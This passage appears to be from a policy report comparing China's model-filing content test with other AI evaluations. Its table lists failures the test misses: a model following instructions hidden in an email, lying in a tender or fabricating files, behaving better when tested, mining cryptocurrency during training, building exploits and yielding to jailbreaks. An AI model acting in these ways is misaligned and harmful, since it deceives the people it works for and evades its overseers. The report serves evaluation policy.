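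Reuters found no real escape by a Chinese agent, but Scott Singer cautioned that incidents in China might not become public. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese models might not yet be advanced enough for developers to encounter such cases.

### Which failures the content test could have caught

GLM-5.2 shows that the filing test's prepared questions can reveal little about severe risks. A model that refuses most openly malicious requests could do well on those questions and still build exploits whenever a request looks like ordinary security work.

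| Failure | Could the filing test have caught it? | What would test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Answering sensitive biology questions asked directly | Yes, if the developer included such questions | A larger question bank written by biologists |
| Giving harmful answers after a jailbreak | Only if the questions included jailbreaks | Repeated attempts by skilled testers |
| Building exploits without an openly malicious request | No | A dangerous-capability test |
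| Following instructions hidden in an email | No | A security test of the agent with its tools |
| Lying in a tender or fabricating files | Very unlikely | A long agent task, checked against records of what happened |
| Behaving better during a test | No | Comparing artificial tests with realistic ones |
| Mining cryptocurrency during training | No | Monitoring before the model is finished |

The clearest missed opportunity is in biology, since developers could add biology questions to their own test questions with very little work. Catching jailbreaks takes more work, because assessors would have to keep trying after a model refuses.

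To detect the behavior in the exploit, email and tender cases, a tester has to watch what a model does with tools over many steps. The filing duty doesn't cover an agent still in training, like ROME, no matter how much harm it could do from the developer's servers.

Chinese and American tests set nearly opposite standards for political content. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and about 7 percent in English, and it treats a high score as censorship. The Chinese filing test requires models to refuse questions on some of the same subjects, so a model prepared well for that test can fail CAISI's censorship test as a result.
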